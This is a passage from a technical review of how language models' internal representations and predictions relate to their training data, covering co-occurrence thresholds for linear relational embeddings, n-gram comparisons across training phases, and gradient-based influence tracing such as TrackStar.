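Merullo and colleagues used 25 factual relations from the same dataset, with 10,488 different subjects and objects. They left out the relation between landmarks and continents because 74% of its answers are Antarctica. They studied GPT-J, trained on the Pile, and the 1B and 7B versions of OLMo, trained on the Dolma corpus. For OLMo, they also tested eight training checkpoints, saved between 41 billion and 2 trillion tokens.

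They fitted each relation's LRE on the same eight examples at every checkpoint, including any the model got wrong, so that the checkpoints would be comparable. They relied mainly on the causality score because a barely trained model often predicts the same token for every subject, and an LRE can match those predictions perfectly without capturing anything about the relation.

The count for a fact is the number of times its subject and object occur together. This is only a proxy for how often the fact is stated, because a text can mention Davis and a trumpet without saying that he played one. Nadkarni and colleagues checked the documents that such a search finds. Most were on a related topic, but only a fraction contained enough information to answer the question.

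Merullo and colleagues count two terms as appearing together when both occur in the same training sequence. Developers make these sequences by joining documents and cutting them to a fixed length, and the model trains on a batch of sequences at each step. OLMo's developers released enough information to rebuild the batches exactly. Merullo and colleagues wrote a program, Batch Search, that goes through the batches and counts the pairs. It took about a day on 900 processors to search roughly 2 trillion tokens. Because the batches are in their original order, the program can count how often a pair had appeared in training by any given checkpoint. An index of the finished corpus, such as infini-gram's, doesn't record that order.

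No such batches were available for GPT-J, so the researchers used WIMBD, the search tool from *What's in My Big Data?*, which counts the documents that contain both terms. To see how much the choice of method matters, they compared the two on OLMo's full training data. The counts had a correlation of 0.99, and the slope of the line relating batch counts to WIMBD counts was 0.94, so the WIMBD counts were about 6% too high overall.

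WIMBD's pair counts are too high because some documents are much longer than a training sequence. The longest document in the Pile, according to Elazar and colleagues, is an encyclopedia of the social sciences with 28 million tokens. WIMBD counts any two terms in it as a pair, even if they are several volumes apart. If the encyclopedia were cut into sequences of 2,000 tokens, it would become about 14,000 pieces, and most of those pairs would never appear in the same piece.

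Counting by sequence can also give higher numbers than counting by document. A long biography of Davis is one document but may produce several sequences that mention the trumpet. A sequence may also contain the end of one document and the start of another, so two unrelated texts can produce a pair. The slope of 0.94 is the net result of all these differences. It depends mainly on the most common pairs, so the error for a particular rare pair could be much larger. Still, a 6% difference hardly matters in a study where the counts range from a handful to hundreds of thousands.

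### Thresholds of one to four thousand

Across relations, the causality score had a correlation of 0.82 with the logarithm of the average co-occurrence count, compared with 0.66 with the frequency of the subjects alone and 0.59 with that of the objects alone. If LREs simply formed for famous people and places, the subject's own frequency should predict them about as well as the pair's.

The researchers also looked for the average count above which relations reliably had good LREs, meaning a mean causality score above 0.9:

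| Model | Corpus | How pairs were counted | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | The Pile | Whole documents | 1,097 |
| OLMo 7B | Dolma | Training sequences | 1,998 |
| OLMo 1B | Dolma | Training sequences | 4,447 |

The two OLMo models learned from the same corpus, yet the smaller one needed more than twice as many co-occurrences. Frequency therefore can't be the whole explanation, and model size very likely matters too. The gap between GPT-J and OLMo 7B is harder to interpret because the two models have different corpora and tokenizers, and their co-occurrences were counted differently.

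These thresholds are easy to misapply to single facts because they are averages over a whole relation. For example, if five of a relation's 100 pairs occurred 40,000 times each and the rest never occurred, the average would be 2,000, but no pair would have a count near 2,000. Relations above the thresholds consistently had good LREs, but so did some relations below them.

Counts and LRE quality could correlate during training simply because both tend to rise as training goes on. The checkpoints make it possible to test this. The first comes after 41 billion tokens, about 2% of the way through training. If pairs occur evenly throughout the data, one that ends training with 2,000 co-occurrences would have about 40 at this checkpoint, while one fifty times as common would already have 2,000. Merullo and colleagues found that relations above the threshold were very likely to have good LREs even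 at the first checkpoint, while rarer relations still lacked them much later. The count therefore predicted LRE quality better than the amount of training did.

This is the strongest part of the study, but it doesn't rule out one alternative explanation. The relations that are common early in training are also common at the end. Facts about countries, for example, are frequent at every checkpoint, while facts about constellations are rare. If something other than frequency makes facts about countries easy to represent linearly, the checkpoints would show the same pattern. Measuring more checkpoints doesn't add relations, and the study has only 25.

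### Estimating counts from the model

If LRE quality follows frequency, it should be possible to use it to estimate how often a term occurred in training data that outsiders can't search. Merullo and colleagues trained a regression model to predict the number of times a term occurs in the pretraining corpus from measurements of how well an LRE works for a fact. They tested it on relations it had not been fitted to, and on a different language model with a different corpus. The LRE measurements were much more informative than the language model's accuracy and the probabilities it gave to the answers.

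Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Linear structure of relations forms in LMs' hidden representations*, a conference poster on the same work, give three examples:

| Fact | Term counted | True count | Estimate | Wrong by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emma Watson's university | Brown University | 80,660 | 57,867 | 1.4 |
| India's currency | Rupee | 36,055 | 68,523 | 1.9 |
| Nvidia's CEO | Jensen Huang | 1,603 | 575 | 2.8 |

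Posters tend to show good examples, so typical errors may be larger. Even with the errors shown, the method could not determine whether one corpus mentions a term twice as often as another. But an estimate within a factor of three is still informative, because term counts in a large corpus range from a few hundred to many millions.

The method also needs the model's weights, because the LRE comes from the Jacobian, so it works for open-weight models with secret data but not for models available only through an API. Factors other than frequency that affect LREs also affect its estimates. For example, OLMo 1B needs more co-occurrences than OLMo 7B for an equally good LRE, so a regression fitted to the larger model would probably underestimate the counts for the smaller one. The method estimates a total for the whole corpus, so it cannot show which slice a term came from.

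### Frequency and correct answers

The idea that simple structure depends on frequency is older than current language models. In the 2010s, researchers found that they could do a kind of arithmetic with word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers. For example, the vector for Paris minus the vector for France plus the vector for Spain was close to the vector for Madrid. This worked for only some relations, and in 2019 Ethayarajh and colleagues linked its success to how often the words occurred in the training text.

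Research on modern models first examined their answers. As described earlier, Razeghi and colleagues and Kandpal and colleagues linked term counts to accuracy in reasoning and in recalling facts. Others measured a subject's popularity by its Wikipedia page views. Merullo and colleagues extended this work to hidden states and found that accuracy on a relation was also highly correlated with the quality of its LRE.

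Later studies have mostly confirmed the link between frequency and accuracy, but they also show exceptions. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, trained 12 small models on a copy of English Wikipedia in which they had labelled every mention of a person, place or thing, including mentions such as "the team" or "his hometown" that a search for exact names misses. The number of passages mentioning both the subject and the answer tracked accuracy better than page views or the count for the subject or answer alone. But between checkpoints, the models forgot some facts that had occurred more than a thousand times and learned some that had occurred fewer than ten times.

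*What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) studies models trained further on new documents. How often an entity had occurred was the best predictor of whether a model learned updated facts about it, but the gains for frequent entities soon faded.

However, frequency doesn't predict everything about how models use names. *MemoReason* (2026) tests a model on questions about a supplied text, once with the real names and once with invented ones. If familiar names help, accuracy should fall most when the real names are very common. Across 100 texts, with Olmo 3 7B Think, the correlation between the names' infini-gram counts and the loss of accuracy was −0.10, with a margin of error that includes zero. An average count of names is a crude measure of what the model had learned about them, though.

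### What else goes with frequency

Merullo and colleagues make no causal claim, and common facts differ from rare ones in several other ways. For example, a fact that occurs 2,000 times usually occurs in many different wordings. In the experiments with artificial biographies described in *Facts in Stats* (2025), models could answer questions about a fact only if the training text had stated it in several ways. The average count could therefore be a proxy for the number of wordings, in which case 2,000 copies of one sentence would have much less effect than the thresholds suggest.

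The answers differ as well. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, repeated the comparison with Olmo 3 7B and 28 relations. They also introduced a measure they call the entity lens. It takes the hidden state for a subject in the neutral prompt "Miles Davis is known for" and uses an averaged Jacobian to find which tokens that state favours. The score is high if the model's answer to the actual question, "trumpet" in this case, ranks near the top, although the lens uses no information about instruments. They then correlated each measure with the faithfulness of the LREs:

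| Measure | Correlation with faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Documents mentioning the subject | 0.14 |
| Documents mentioning both | 0.46 |
| Documents mentioning the object | 0.57 |
| Entity lens | 0.74 |

Co-occurrence is a much weaker predictor here than in the earlier study, and slightly weaker than the object's own frequency. The two results are not directly comparable, because Rohweder and colleagues measured faithfulness instead of causality, used rank correlations, and counted whole documents. With 28 relations, a correlation of 0.46 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.7, so the order of the two middle rows could easily be due to chance. But the result suggests that 0.82 is not a general figure for how closely LREs follow co-occurrence.

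The score is part of the problem because Rohweder and colleagues, like Hernandez and colleagues, check only the first token of each answer. When they asked which university a person attended, the model's first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people. The LRE's faithfulness for this relation was 59%, exactly what a formula that always produced "University" would get. An object's first token can therefore be both frequent and easy to match, even if the formula captures no fact about the subject.

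Two relations about the birth and election years of US presidents at first scored 100%, because the tokenizer put a separate space token before each year and both the model and the formula predicted the space. After a correction they scored 74% and 79%. Without the correction, the entity lens's correlation would have been 0.42 instead of 0.74. Since two faulty relations out of 28 can change the result that much, any correlation across 25 relations should be treated with care.

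Rohweder and colleagues conclude that an LRE works when the subject's hidden state already makes the answer prominent, whatever the question. This is compatible with the explanation from frequency. Text that often mentions Davis with his trumpet could make "trumpet" prominent in his hidden state, and that prominence could then make the LRE work. To find out whether frequency matters in any other way, one could check whether counts still predict faithfulness among relations with similar lens scores.

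The number of possible answers may also explain low faithfulness, as Hernandez and colleagues suspected from the start. Olmo 3 7B trained on about 15 times as much text as the Pile contains, so many company–CEO pairs probably appear more often in its training data. Yet the faithfulness of that relation is 5%, about the same as in GPT-J. The relations between people and their fathers or mothers score only 7%. All three relations have hundreds of possible answers, nearly all of them correct for just one subject. Counting the company–CEO pairs in both corpora would test whether they are in fact more frequent in Olmo's data, as this comparison assumes.

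### Which data to change

Testing whether co-occurrence itself matters would require changing it while holding the other candidate causes fixed. One could take a relation well above the threshold and replace the documents that mention both subject and object with documents that mention only one of them, keeping each term's frequency and the set of possible answers the same. If a model trained on the altered data had a much lower causality score for that relation but not for others, co-occurrence would be a cause of the LRE. Adding enough documents about a rare relation to take it past the threshold would test whether the score rises. To separate the effects of repetition and varied wording, one could train a model on invented facts, stating some 2,000 times in one wording and others 2,000 times in many.

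Nadkarni and colleagues ran experiments close to the first two, but measured accuracy as the outcome. They reran OLMo 2's early training with changes to the data. When they removed documents in which a fact's subject and object occurred together, the model learned fewer of those facts, while its accuracy on other facts barely changed. Adding such documents had the opposite effect. This is good evidence that these documents help cause the model to learn facts, although it still learned many of the facts whose documents were removed.

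It isn't yet evidence about LREs, because GPT-J's answers about CEOs show that a model can learn facts without a working LRE. The easiest next step would be to fit LREs to the retrained OLMo 2 checkpoints and compare their causality scores with those of the originals. A clear difference would be more informative than no difference, because the retrained stretches come so early in training that few relations may have had enough co-occurrences to form an LRE.

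## Next-word predictions compared with n-gram counts

The co-occurrence counts used to study facts can link words hundreds of tokens apart, but much of English is predictable from a far shorter stretch of text. For example, the next word after "on the other" is often "hand", and a table of four-word counts is enough to predict it. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) used infini-gram to measure how much of a model's behaviour such counts can account for, and how that changes during training.

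### Stupid Backoff

A 5-gram model estimates the probability of a word from the four words before it. Many sensible continuations never occur after those exact four words, so a simple ratio of counts would give them a probability of zero. Michaelov and colleagues compared logarithms of probabilities, and zero has no logarithm. They therefore used Stupid Backoff, a rule that Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007), in *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, applied to n-gram models built from up to 2 trillion tokens:

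$$S(w_i \mid w_{i-(n-1):i-1}) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\mathrm{cnt}(w_{i-(n-1):i})}{\mathrm{cnt}(w_{i-(n-1):i-1})} & \text{if } \mathrm{cnt}(w_{i-(n-1):i}) > 0 \\[2ex] 0.4\; S(w_i \mid w_{i-(n-2):i-1}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the word has followed this context before, its score is the usual ratio. If not, the rule drops the leftmost word of the context, tries again, and multiplies the result by 0.4. When no context is left, the score is the word's share of the whole corpus. (The appendix by Michaelov and colleagues prints the second line without shortening the context. This must be a misprint, because the calculation would never end.)

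Suppose "lit the old brass" occurs 20 times in a corpus but "lantern" never follows it. The shorter context "the old brass" occurs 300 times, 12 of them before "lantern", so Stupid Backoff gives "lantern" a score of 0.4 × 12/300 = 0.016. "Kettle" follows neither context, but it follows "old brass" in 50 of 2,000 cases, so it scores 0.4² × 50/2,000 = 0.004. The ∞-gram estimate would give both words zero because it stops at the longest context that occurs. Stupid Backoff omits the correction that older backoff models use, so its scores can add up to more than one. For example, if "lamp" followed "lit the old brass" all 20 times, it would score 1, and the scores for "lantern" and "kettle" would bring the total to at least 1.02.

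### Three phases of training

Michaelov and colleagues examined 1,418 checkpoints. Most came from Pythia, a family of open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile. The rest came from models trained on OpenWebText. These were GPT-2 models trained by another group and 18 small models the researchers trained themselves, six each using Pythia's transformer architecture, Mamba and RWKV. Mamba and RWKV carry a running summary of the text instead of using attention heads. The researchers counted n-grams in each model's training corpus, using the public Pile index for Pythia and building their own index of OpenWebText for the rest.

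The test consisted of 77,999 words from a different web corpus, each preceded by the start of its sentence. The researchers used infini-gram to exclude passages that occurred in either training corpus, so no model could have memorised a test passage whole. They compared the log-probability that each model assigned to the actual next word with the word's n-gram score, for n from 1 to 5.

In every model, the predictions early in training correlated best with unigram scores, which reflect only how common a word is. The correlation with bigrams peaked next, followed by those with three-, four- and five-word sequences, in that order. Correlations with shorter n-grams fell as those with longer ones rose, and they fell furthest in the largest models. By the end of training, small models' predictions correlated almost as well with long n-grams as large models' did, but more strongly with short ones.

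The amount of training text after which a given n fits best varies between models. Larger Pythia models generally went through the sequence earlier than smaller ones, while the larger of the two GPT-2 sizes went through it later. Models trained on OpenWebText needed fewer steps than Pythia, even though each of their steps covered about a quarter as many tokens. Architecture seems to matter less. From step 80 onwards, the predictions of any two of the 18 small models at the same step had a correlation of at least 0.93, even when their architectures differed.

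To see how much the simple predictors explain together, the researchers fitted a regression at every checkpoint. It predicted the model's log-probability from the word's unigram score, its 5-gram score, and its semantic similarity to the preceding words, measured with word vectors. The results fall into three phases:

| Phase | Weight on word frequency | Weight on 5-gram score | Variance explained |
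|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rises sharply to its peak | Slightly below zero | Peaks at 86–98%, depending on the model |
| 2 | Falls | Rises sharply | Falls |
| 3 | Levels off | Levels off | Stays at 50% or more |

The paper's headline figure of 98% comes from the end of the first phase, when a model has learned little beyond which words are common. For a fully trained model, the three predictors explain at least half of the variance. N-grams alone would explain somewhat less, since semantic similarity is one of the three.

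A regression that explains half of the variance still has a typical error 71% as large as it would have with no predictors. And because the regression compares different words in different passages, part of its fit comes from "the" being more probable than "lantern" almost everywhere. It doesn't test whether the model and the n-gram counts rank the same next word highest in a given passage.

The fit with n-gram scores fell most in the largest Pythia models, which by then also did better than the small ones on standard benchmarks. Michaelov and colleagues suggest these models had started using more complex cues. Even late in training, though, models gave common words more probability than the 5-gram scores alone would predict.

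### Agreement with the longest match

An earlier comparison by Liu and colleagues allowed contexts longer than four words. They took 50 documents from each part of the Pile's validation set and calculated ∞-gram estimates from its training set. They counted a token as agreeing if the estimate gave it a probability above 0.5. By this measure, 47% of tokens agreed, compared with 29% for a 5-gram model. Agreement was above 75% when the match was at least 15 tokens long (n of 16 or more). It was also 75% when only one token had followed the matched context in the training set, which was the case for more than half of the text. The estimates worked well for completing long words, stock phrases and names, but not for recalling facts.

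These figures measure how predictable human writing is from other human writing, without using a neural model. They are probably higher than they would be for entirely new text, because the validation documents come from the same sources as the training set. The researchers removed a training document only if at least 80% of its 13-token strings also appeared in the evaluation data, so shorter quotations and boilerplate could remain.

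Liu and colleagues then gave language models the first 50 tokens of each document and analysed the continuations. The results depended on the decoding method, which is how a program picks each token from the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Temperature sampling makes the distribution flatter or sharper, then draws at random from all of it. Nucleus sampling draws at random from only the most probable tokens, keeping just enough of them to reach a set total probability.

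With Llama-2 70B, more randomness in decoding led to shorter matches and lower agreement. Greedy decoding produced longer matches than those found in human text, while nucleus sampling came closest to the human pattern. This partly answers the question OLMoTrace left open about how many matches human writing would have.

Larger models produced slightly longer matches and higher agreement. Under greedy decoding, agreement rose and fell as matches got longer. For Llama-2 7B, it dropped sharply at n = 20, 24, 28 and 32. Liu and colleagues suspect that the way these models encode token positions causes this fluctuation, but didn't test the idea.

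### Llama-2 and the wrong corpus

Michaelov and colleagues compared each model with its own training corpus. Liu and colleagues compared Llama-2's text with the Pile, and nobody outside Meta knows whether the Pile was part of Llama-2's training data. The 47% agreement for human text doesn't depend on whether it was. The finding that greedy decoding makes Llama-2's text more like the Pile doesn't depend on it either, because the model and the index were the same for all three decoding methods.

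Liu and colleagues suggest that greedy decoding could lead to too much memorisation of training data, and that larger models memorise more. But a match in the Pile may be a common phrase that Llama-2 learned elsewhere, and a passage copied from a source outside the Pile would look original. The GPT-Neo models and GPT-J, which Liu and colleagues also tested, provide better evidence because they were trained on the Pile. Even for these models, agreement may rise with size only because larger models are better at predicting ordinary English.

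Text generated by GPT-Neo and GPT-J agreed with the Pile more than text generated by Llama-2 did, and Liu and colleagues think this is probably because GPT-Neo and GPT-J were trained on the Pile. Model size can't explain the difference, because these models are smaller than the Llama-2 models and larger models tend to agree more. The tokenizer might explain it, since the two groups split text differently and the researchers had to build a separate index for each.

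### Why a close fit doesn't show stored n-grams

It is tempting to conclude from these correlations that a language model contains something like a table of n-grams. But any good predictor of English would show them. Let $C$ be the full context and $h$ its last four words. If a model's probabilities are accurate, then for any word $w$

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,p(w \mid C) \;\middle|\; C \text{ ends in } h\,\right] = P(w \mid h)$$

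The left side is the average of the model's predictions over all contexts that end in $h$. The right side is the 5-gram probability. The same holds for shorter endings. Suppose a quarter of the passages containing "the old brass" are set in lighthouses, and a model gives "lantern" a probability of 0.13 in those passages and 0.01 in the rest. The average is 0.04, which equals the 12/300 from the counts. The model's predictions would follow the n-gram statistics on average even if it relied entirely on the setting of the story.

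The size of the models is another reason to doubt that they store a full table of n-gram counts. Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, compared Pythia with 5-gram scores on words that people had supplied to complete sentences such as "He hated bees and feared encountering a". The rank correlation was highest for the 70-million-parameter model, at 0.57, and only 0.44 for the 2.8-billion-parameter model. At four bytes per parameter, the smaller model takes up 280 megabytes, which is far too little to hold a full 5-gram table for a trillion-token corpus, since that takes up terabytes. The model may have stored some common n-grams, but most of the fit must come from a much more compressed summary of the text.

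When Liu and colleagues averaged GPT-J's predictions with ∞-gram estimates from the Pile, its own training corpus, perplexity on the test set fell from 6.51 to 5.85. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better.) The counts wouldn't have helped if GPT-J had stored the corpus's n-gram statistics and used them well, though some of the gain may come from passages shared between the test and training sets. For Llama-2 13B, adding counts from the Pile and RedPajama closed 23% of the gap to perfect prediction on the Pile's test set. On newly written Wikipedia articles, simple averaging closed at most 6% of the gap, while a version that adjusted the weight of the counts case by case closed 3% to 20%.

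Magnusson, Smith and Koh (2026), in *The COUNT*, got a similar benefit by feeding n-gram counts into models during training. Ordinary models would have needed 46% to 89% more computation to reach the same loss. But this is weaker evidence about what the weights contain, because most of the benefit could come from text the model had never seen. The counts covered the whole Dolma 3 corpus, about 6 trillion tokens, while the largest model trained on roughly 40 billion.

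A fit can also look closer than it is if researchers choose the n-gram rule after seeing the prediction. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, studied a small model trained on simple children's stories, using several hundred rules. Each rule looks at up to seven preceding tokens and keeps, ignores or replaces each one with a wildcard. For every prediction, Nguyen selected the rule whose probabilities came closest to the model's:

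| Rule | Same top token as the model |
|---|---|
| Longest context found in the training data | 56.7% |
| Best length of context, selected for each prediction | 65.6% |
| Best of all rules, selected for each prediction | 78.0% |

Only the first row is a rule that someone could apply without knowing the model's answer. With hundreds of rules to choose from, some will match by chance. Nguyen calls the rules descriptions rather than explanations because the method does not predict which rule will fit.

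To show that a model stores n-grams, researchers have to look inside it, and Michaelov and colleagues cite two studies that did. One found individual neurons that respond to particular n-grams, and the other found small circuits in Pythia that predict a token from the one before it. Models therefore probably do some n-gram prediction, but the correlations can't show how much of their behaviour comes from it.

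### Why the fit doesn't identify a slice

Michaelov and colleagues swapped the corpora in their regressions, using OpenWebText counts for Pythia and Pile counts for the other models, and the fit barely changed. Jacobs and Grobol took their 5-gram scores from Wikipedia alone, and these also correlated with Pythia's predictions, although Wikipedia is a small part of the Pile, on which Pythia was trained. Short n-grams of ordinary English have similar frequencies in most large collections of text, so a good fit with one collection is weak evidence of where a model learned them.

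The choice of test words made this result more likely. Michaelov and colleagues used only sentences with no capital letters after the first word, which excludes nearly all names, and only words that are a single token in every model. The test therefore mostly left out the strings most typical of one slice, such as usernames, code or legal citations, and swapping the corpus could make a large difference for those strings.

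Liu and colleagues measured how much ∞-gram estimates improved Llama-2's predictions for text from particular parts of the Pile. Counts from the matching part alone helped about as much as counts from the whole Pile. That part was therefore the most informative about the text, but this doesn't show that Llama-2 learned anything from it.

One comparison does change the training data. Jacobs and Grobol compared two versions of Pythia, one trained on the full Pile and one on a copy with duplicates removed. They found that removing duplicates weakened the correlation between the models' predictions and Wikipedia 5-grams, especially in small models. This suggests that repeated text causes part of the correlation, but the duplicates came from all over the Pile, not just Wikipedia.

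To find which slice of the pretraining data best matches the model's predictions, one could calculate 5-gram scores separately for each slice and test the model only on four-word contexts where the most likely next word differs between slices, such as code and fiction. The model's preference would show which slice it resembles more. Retraining without that slice would then show whether the preference depended on it.

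## Finding the documents behind a recalled fact

When a model correctly completes "Disneyland is named after" with "Walt Disney", a researcher can look for the passages behind the answer by searching the training text for passages that mention both names, or by using the model's gradients to estimate which passages made the answer more probable. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) compares the two methods on the full pretraining data of an 8-billion-parameter model. Word search was better at finding passages that state the fact, while gradients were better at finding passages that raise the probability of the answer.

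### The influence function

To trace a recalled fact with an influence function, researchers use a query that consists of the prompt and its answer. Only the answer's tokens count towards the query's loss. For a passage $z_m$ and a query $z_q$, the influence is

$$\mathcal{I}(z_m, z_q) = \nabla L(z_q)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z_m)$$

A positive value means that giving the passage slightly more weight in training would make the answer more probable.

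The factor on the right, $\nabla L(z_m)$, is the gradient of the loss on the passage. It has one number for each of the model's weights, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. The factor on the left is the corresponding gradient for the query. If the two gradients point in similar directions, a change to the weights that helps the model predict the passage also helps it predict the answer.

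The middle factor is the inverse of the Hessian $H$, a matrix that describes how the gradient of the total training loss changes as the weights change. If moving the weights slightly in some direction would make the model much worse on the rest of its training data, a single passage can't move them far in that direction. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ reduces the passage's effect in such directions.

The formula assumes that training has found the weights with the lowest total loss, where the gradient is zero. Giving the passage a small extra weight $\varepsilon$ moves that minimum by $\Delta\theta$, where

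$$H\,\Delta\theta + \varepsilon \nabla L(z_m) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Delta\theta = -\varepsilon H^{-1} \nabla L(z_m)$$

Multiplying $\Delta\theta$ by the query's gradient gives the change in the query's loss, which is $-\varepsilon$ times the influence.

For example, suppose a model has two weights and the total loss curves ten times as sharply for the second weight, so that $H$ has 1 and 10 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The query's gradient is (2, 1). One passage has the gradient (3, 0) and another has (1, 4). Without the Hessian, both passages score 6. With it, the first still scores 6, but the second scores 2 + 4/10 = 2.4, because most of its gradient is in the direction where the loss curves more sharply.

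Real training doesn't meet these assumptions. Developers usually stop before the loss reaches a minimum, and the final weights depend partly on random factors such as the order of the data. Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, point out that influence estimates can therefore differ from the result of retraining without the passage.

### TrackStar's corrections

For a model with 8 billion weights, the Hessian would have 64 quintillion entries, so every practical method approximates it. The method that Chang and colleagues developed, TrackStar, first turns each gradient into a much shorter list of numbers and then compares the lists:

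$$G(z) = R^{-1/2}\, P_d\, \frac{\nabla L(z)}{\sqrt{V}} \qquad\qquad \text{score}(z_m, z_q) = \frac{G(z_m)}{\lVert G(z_m) \rVert} \cdot \frac{G(z_q)}{\lVert G(z_q) \rVert}$$

*Optimizer scaling* is the division by $\sqrt{V}$, where $V$ is an estimate of the average squared gradient for each weight. Without it, weights that have large gradients for almost any text would dominate every comparison. The optimizer, the program that adjusts the weights during training, already stores $V$, so the estimate requires no extra computation.

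*Random projection*, $P_d$, replaces the billions of numbers in a gradient with 65,536 random combinations of them. Dot products between gradients stay roughly the same, and the researchers can store each passage's projected gradient once and reuse it for every query. The projected gradients for all of C4 still take up 87 terabytes, while an infini-gram index of the same documents needs about 1.4 terabytes, at 7 bytes per token.

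*The Hessian approximation*, $R$, is built from the short lists and scales down directions in which many texts have large gradients. A first version kept returning passages that merely resembled the wording of the prompts, such as "is located in the following country". TrackStar therefore mixes a matrix from the training passages with one from the queries:

$$R = \lambda R_{\text{eval}} + (1 - \lambda) R_{\text{train}}$$

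With $\lambda$ set to 0.99 for C4, this reduces the weight of roughly the 1,000 directions the queries share most, so the score depends more on the particular fact.

*Unit norm* divides each list by its length. Without this step, long passages with large gradients rank near the top for many unrelated queries.

### 5,415 facts and two measures

Chang and colleagues trained their model on two passes through the English part of C4, which comes to 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages with their tokenizer. They then searched all of those passages, which were the model's exact training data. They took 5,415 facts from a dataset based on Wikipedia, balancing common and rare ones. They traced the correct answer for every prompt, including 1,592 that the model got wrong.

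The first measure is whether a method finds passages that state the fact. Recall at 10 is the share of facts stated in at least one of the top ten passages. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) averages 1 divided by the position of the first passage that states the fact, so a fact scores 1 if that passage comes first and 0.5 if it comes second. For C4, a language model classified each passage as stating the fact or not. In a manual check of 200 passages, 13% of the positive labels and 11% of the negative labels were wrong.

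The second measure is a tail-patch score. The researchers took the finished model, trained it for one more step on a single passage, and recorded the change in the probability of the answer. They averaged this over the top ten passages for each fact. The changes below are in percentage points:

| Method | MRR | Recall at 10 | Change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 0.845 | +0.83 |
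| Gecko | 0.636 | 0.826 | +0.54 |
| Gradients with optimizer scaling and projection | 0.003 | 0.015 | +0.04 |
| The same with unit norm | 0.252 | 0.393 | +1.95 |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 0.515 | +2.11 |

OLMoTrace orders its results by BM25, a word-based score. Gecko is a separate model that turns texts into vectors to compare their meanings. Neither uses any information about the model under study.

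Unit norm made the largest difference among the corrections. The earlier gradient method TRAK had a mean reciprocal rank (MRR) of 0.401 when it had to pick the right Wikipedia sentence from about 300 candidates, but only 0.001 when the candidates were all 19.6 million sentences. Good results on a few hundred documents are therefore weak evidence that a method will work on a pretraining corpus.

### Why BM25 finds the statements

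Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, give the BM25 formula in a form equivalent to this:

$$\mathrm{BM25}(q, d) = \sum_{w} q_w \,\mathrm{IDF}(w)\, \frac{d_w}{d_w + k_1\left(1 - b + b\,|d|/\bar{D}\right)}$$

$$\mathrm{IDF}(w) = \log\left(1 + \frac{N - n_w + 0.5}{n_w + 0.5}\right)$$

Here $q_w$ and $d_w$ are the number of times word $w$ occurs in the query and the document, $|d|$ is the document's length, and $\bar{D}$ is the average document length. $N$ is the number of documents, $n_w$ is the number that contain $w$, and $k_1$ and $b$ are constants. Each repetition of a word adds less to the score than the one before, and repetitions count for less in long documents.

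BM25 gives rare words by far the most weight. If a surname occurs in 100 of C4's 365 million passages and "country" occurs in 20 million, their IDFs are 15.1 and 2.9. A passage that contains both a rare name and the answer will therefore rank near the top, and such passages often state the fact. But BM25 ignores word order, so a passage that denies the fact in the same words would score just as well.

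The test also suits word search, because the Wikipedia labels partly relied on finding both of a fact's names in one sentence.

### Influential passages that never state the fact

The second measure partly favors TrackStar by design, because one training step changes the answer's probability roughly in proportion to the product of the two gradients, which is also the basis of TrackStar's score. But this can't fully explain TrackStar's advantage, because the version without unit norm had almost no effect on the answers. Chang and colleagues think the corrections mainly remove noise.

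A more surprising comparison uses the Wikipedia sentences labelled as stating each fact. Training on these raised the answer's probability by an average of 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 for the sentences TrackStar chose from the same collection. Many of TrackStar's choices from C4 don't state the fact either:

| Fact | Passage ranked highly by TrackStar | Possible connection |
|---|---|---|
| Disneyland is named after Walt Disney | Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw | Same relation |
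| Lars Johansson speaks Swedish | Family history of Lars Johan Larsson and Sofia Johansdotter | Similar names |
| Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa | Biography of a political scientist also called Alemayehu | Shared Ethiopian first name |
| Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema's native language was Dutch | A note that he was born in Amsterdam | Inference from birthplace |
| Cadillac was formed in Detroit | Notes for a podcast about games and comics | None apparent |

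A search for "Disneyland" and "Walt Disney" would not return the passage about Gerlaw City, yet a passage like it could help a model learn that places are often named after people with a similar name. In the Ethiopian example, the model's answer seems to be a guess. The model may have learned little about the person but linked the first name to Ethiopia and Ethiopia to its capital.

For facts whose two names occur together in 100 to 1,000 passages, nearly 40% of TrackStar's top ten passages state the fact, and another 40% match at least part of one name. TrackStar found more passages that state the fact as models became larger and trained for longer. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that better models rely more on passages that state the facts, although the two measures still disagreed for the largest model.

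The tail-patch score measures what a passage would add to a finished model, which may differ from what it contributed during training. A sentence that taught the model a fact can have little further effect once the model knows it. Consistent with this, TrackStar's Wikipedia sentences raised the probability of the answer by 1.42 points for facts the model got wrong, but by only 0.69 points for those it got right. Matlin and colleagues therefore distinguish a passage's past contribution from its future value. Finding where a model learned a fact requires measuring the past contribution, which means retraining without the passage.

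### Tests with a known source

The gap between the two methods could mean that models learn facts from passages that don't state them, or that gradient methods fail to find passages that do. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so that the documents stating each fact were its only possible source. One task taught the model that a made-up function always returns a particular value, and another taught it arbitrary rules for sending objects to different queues.

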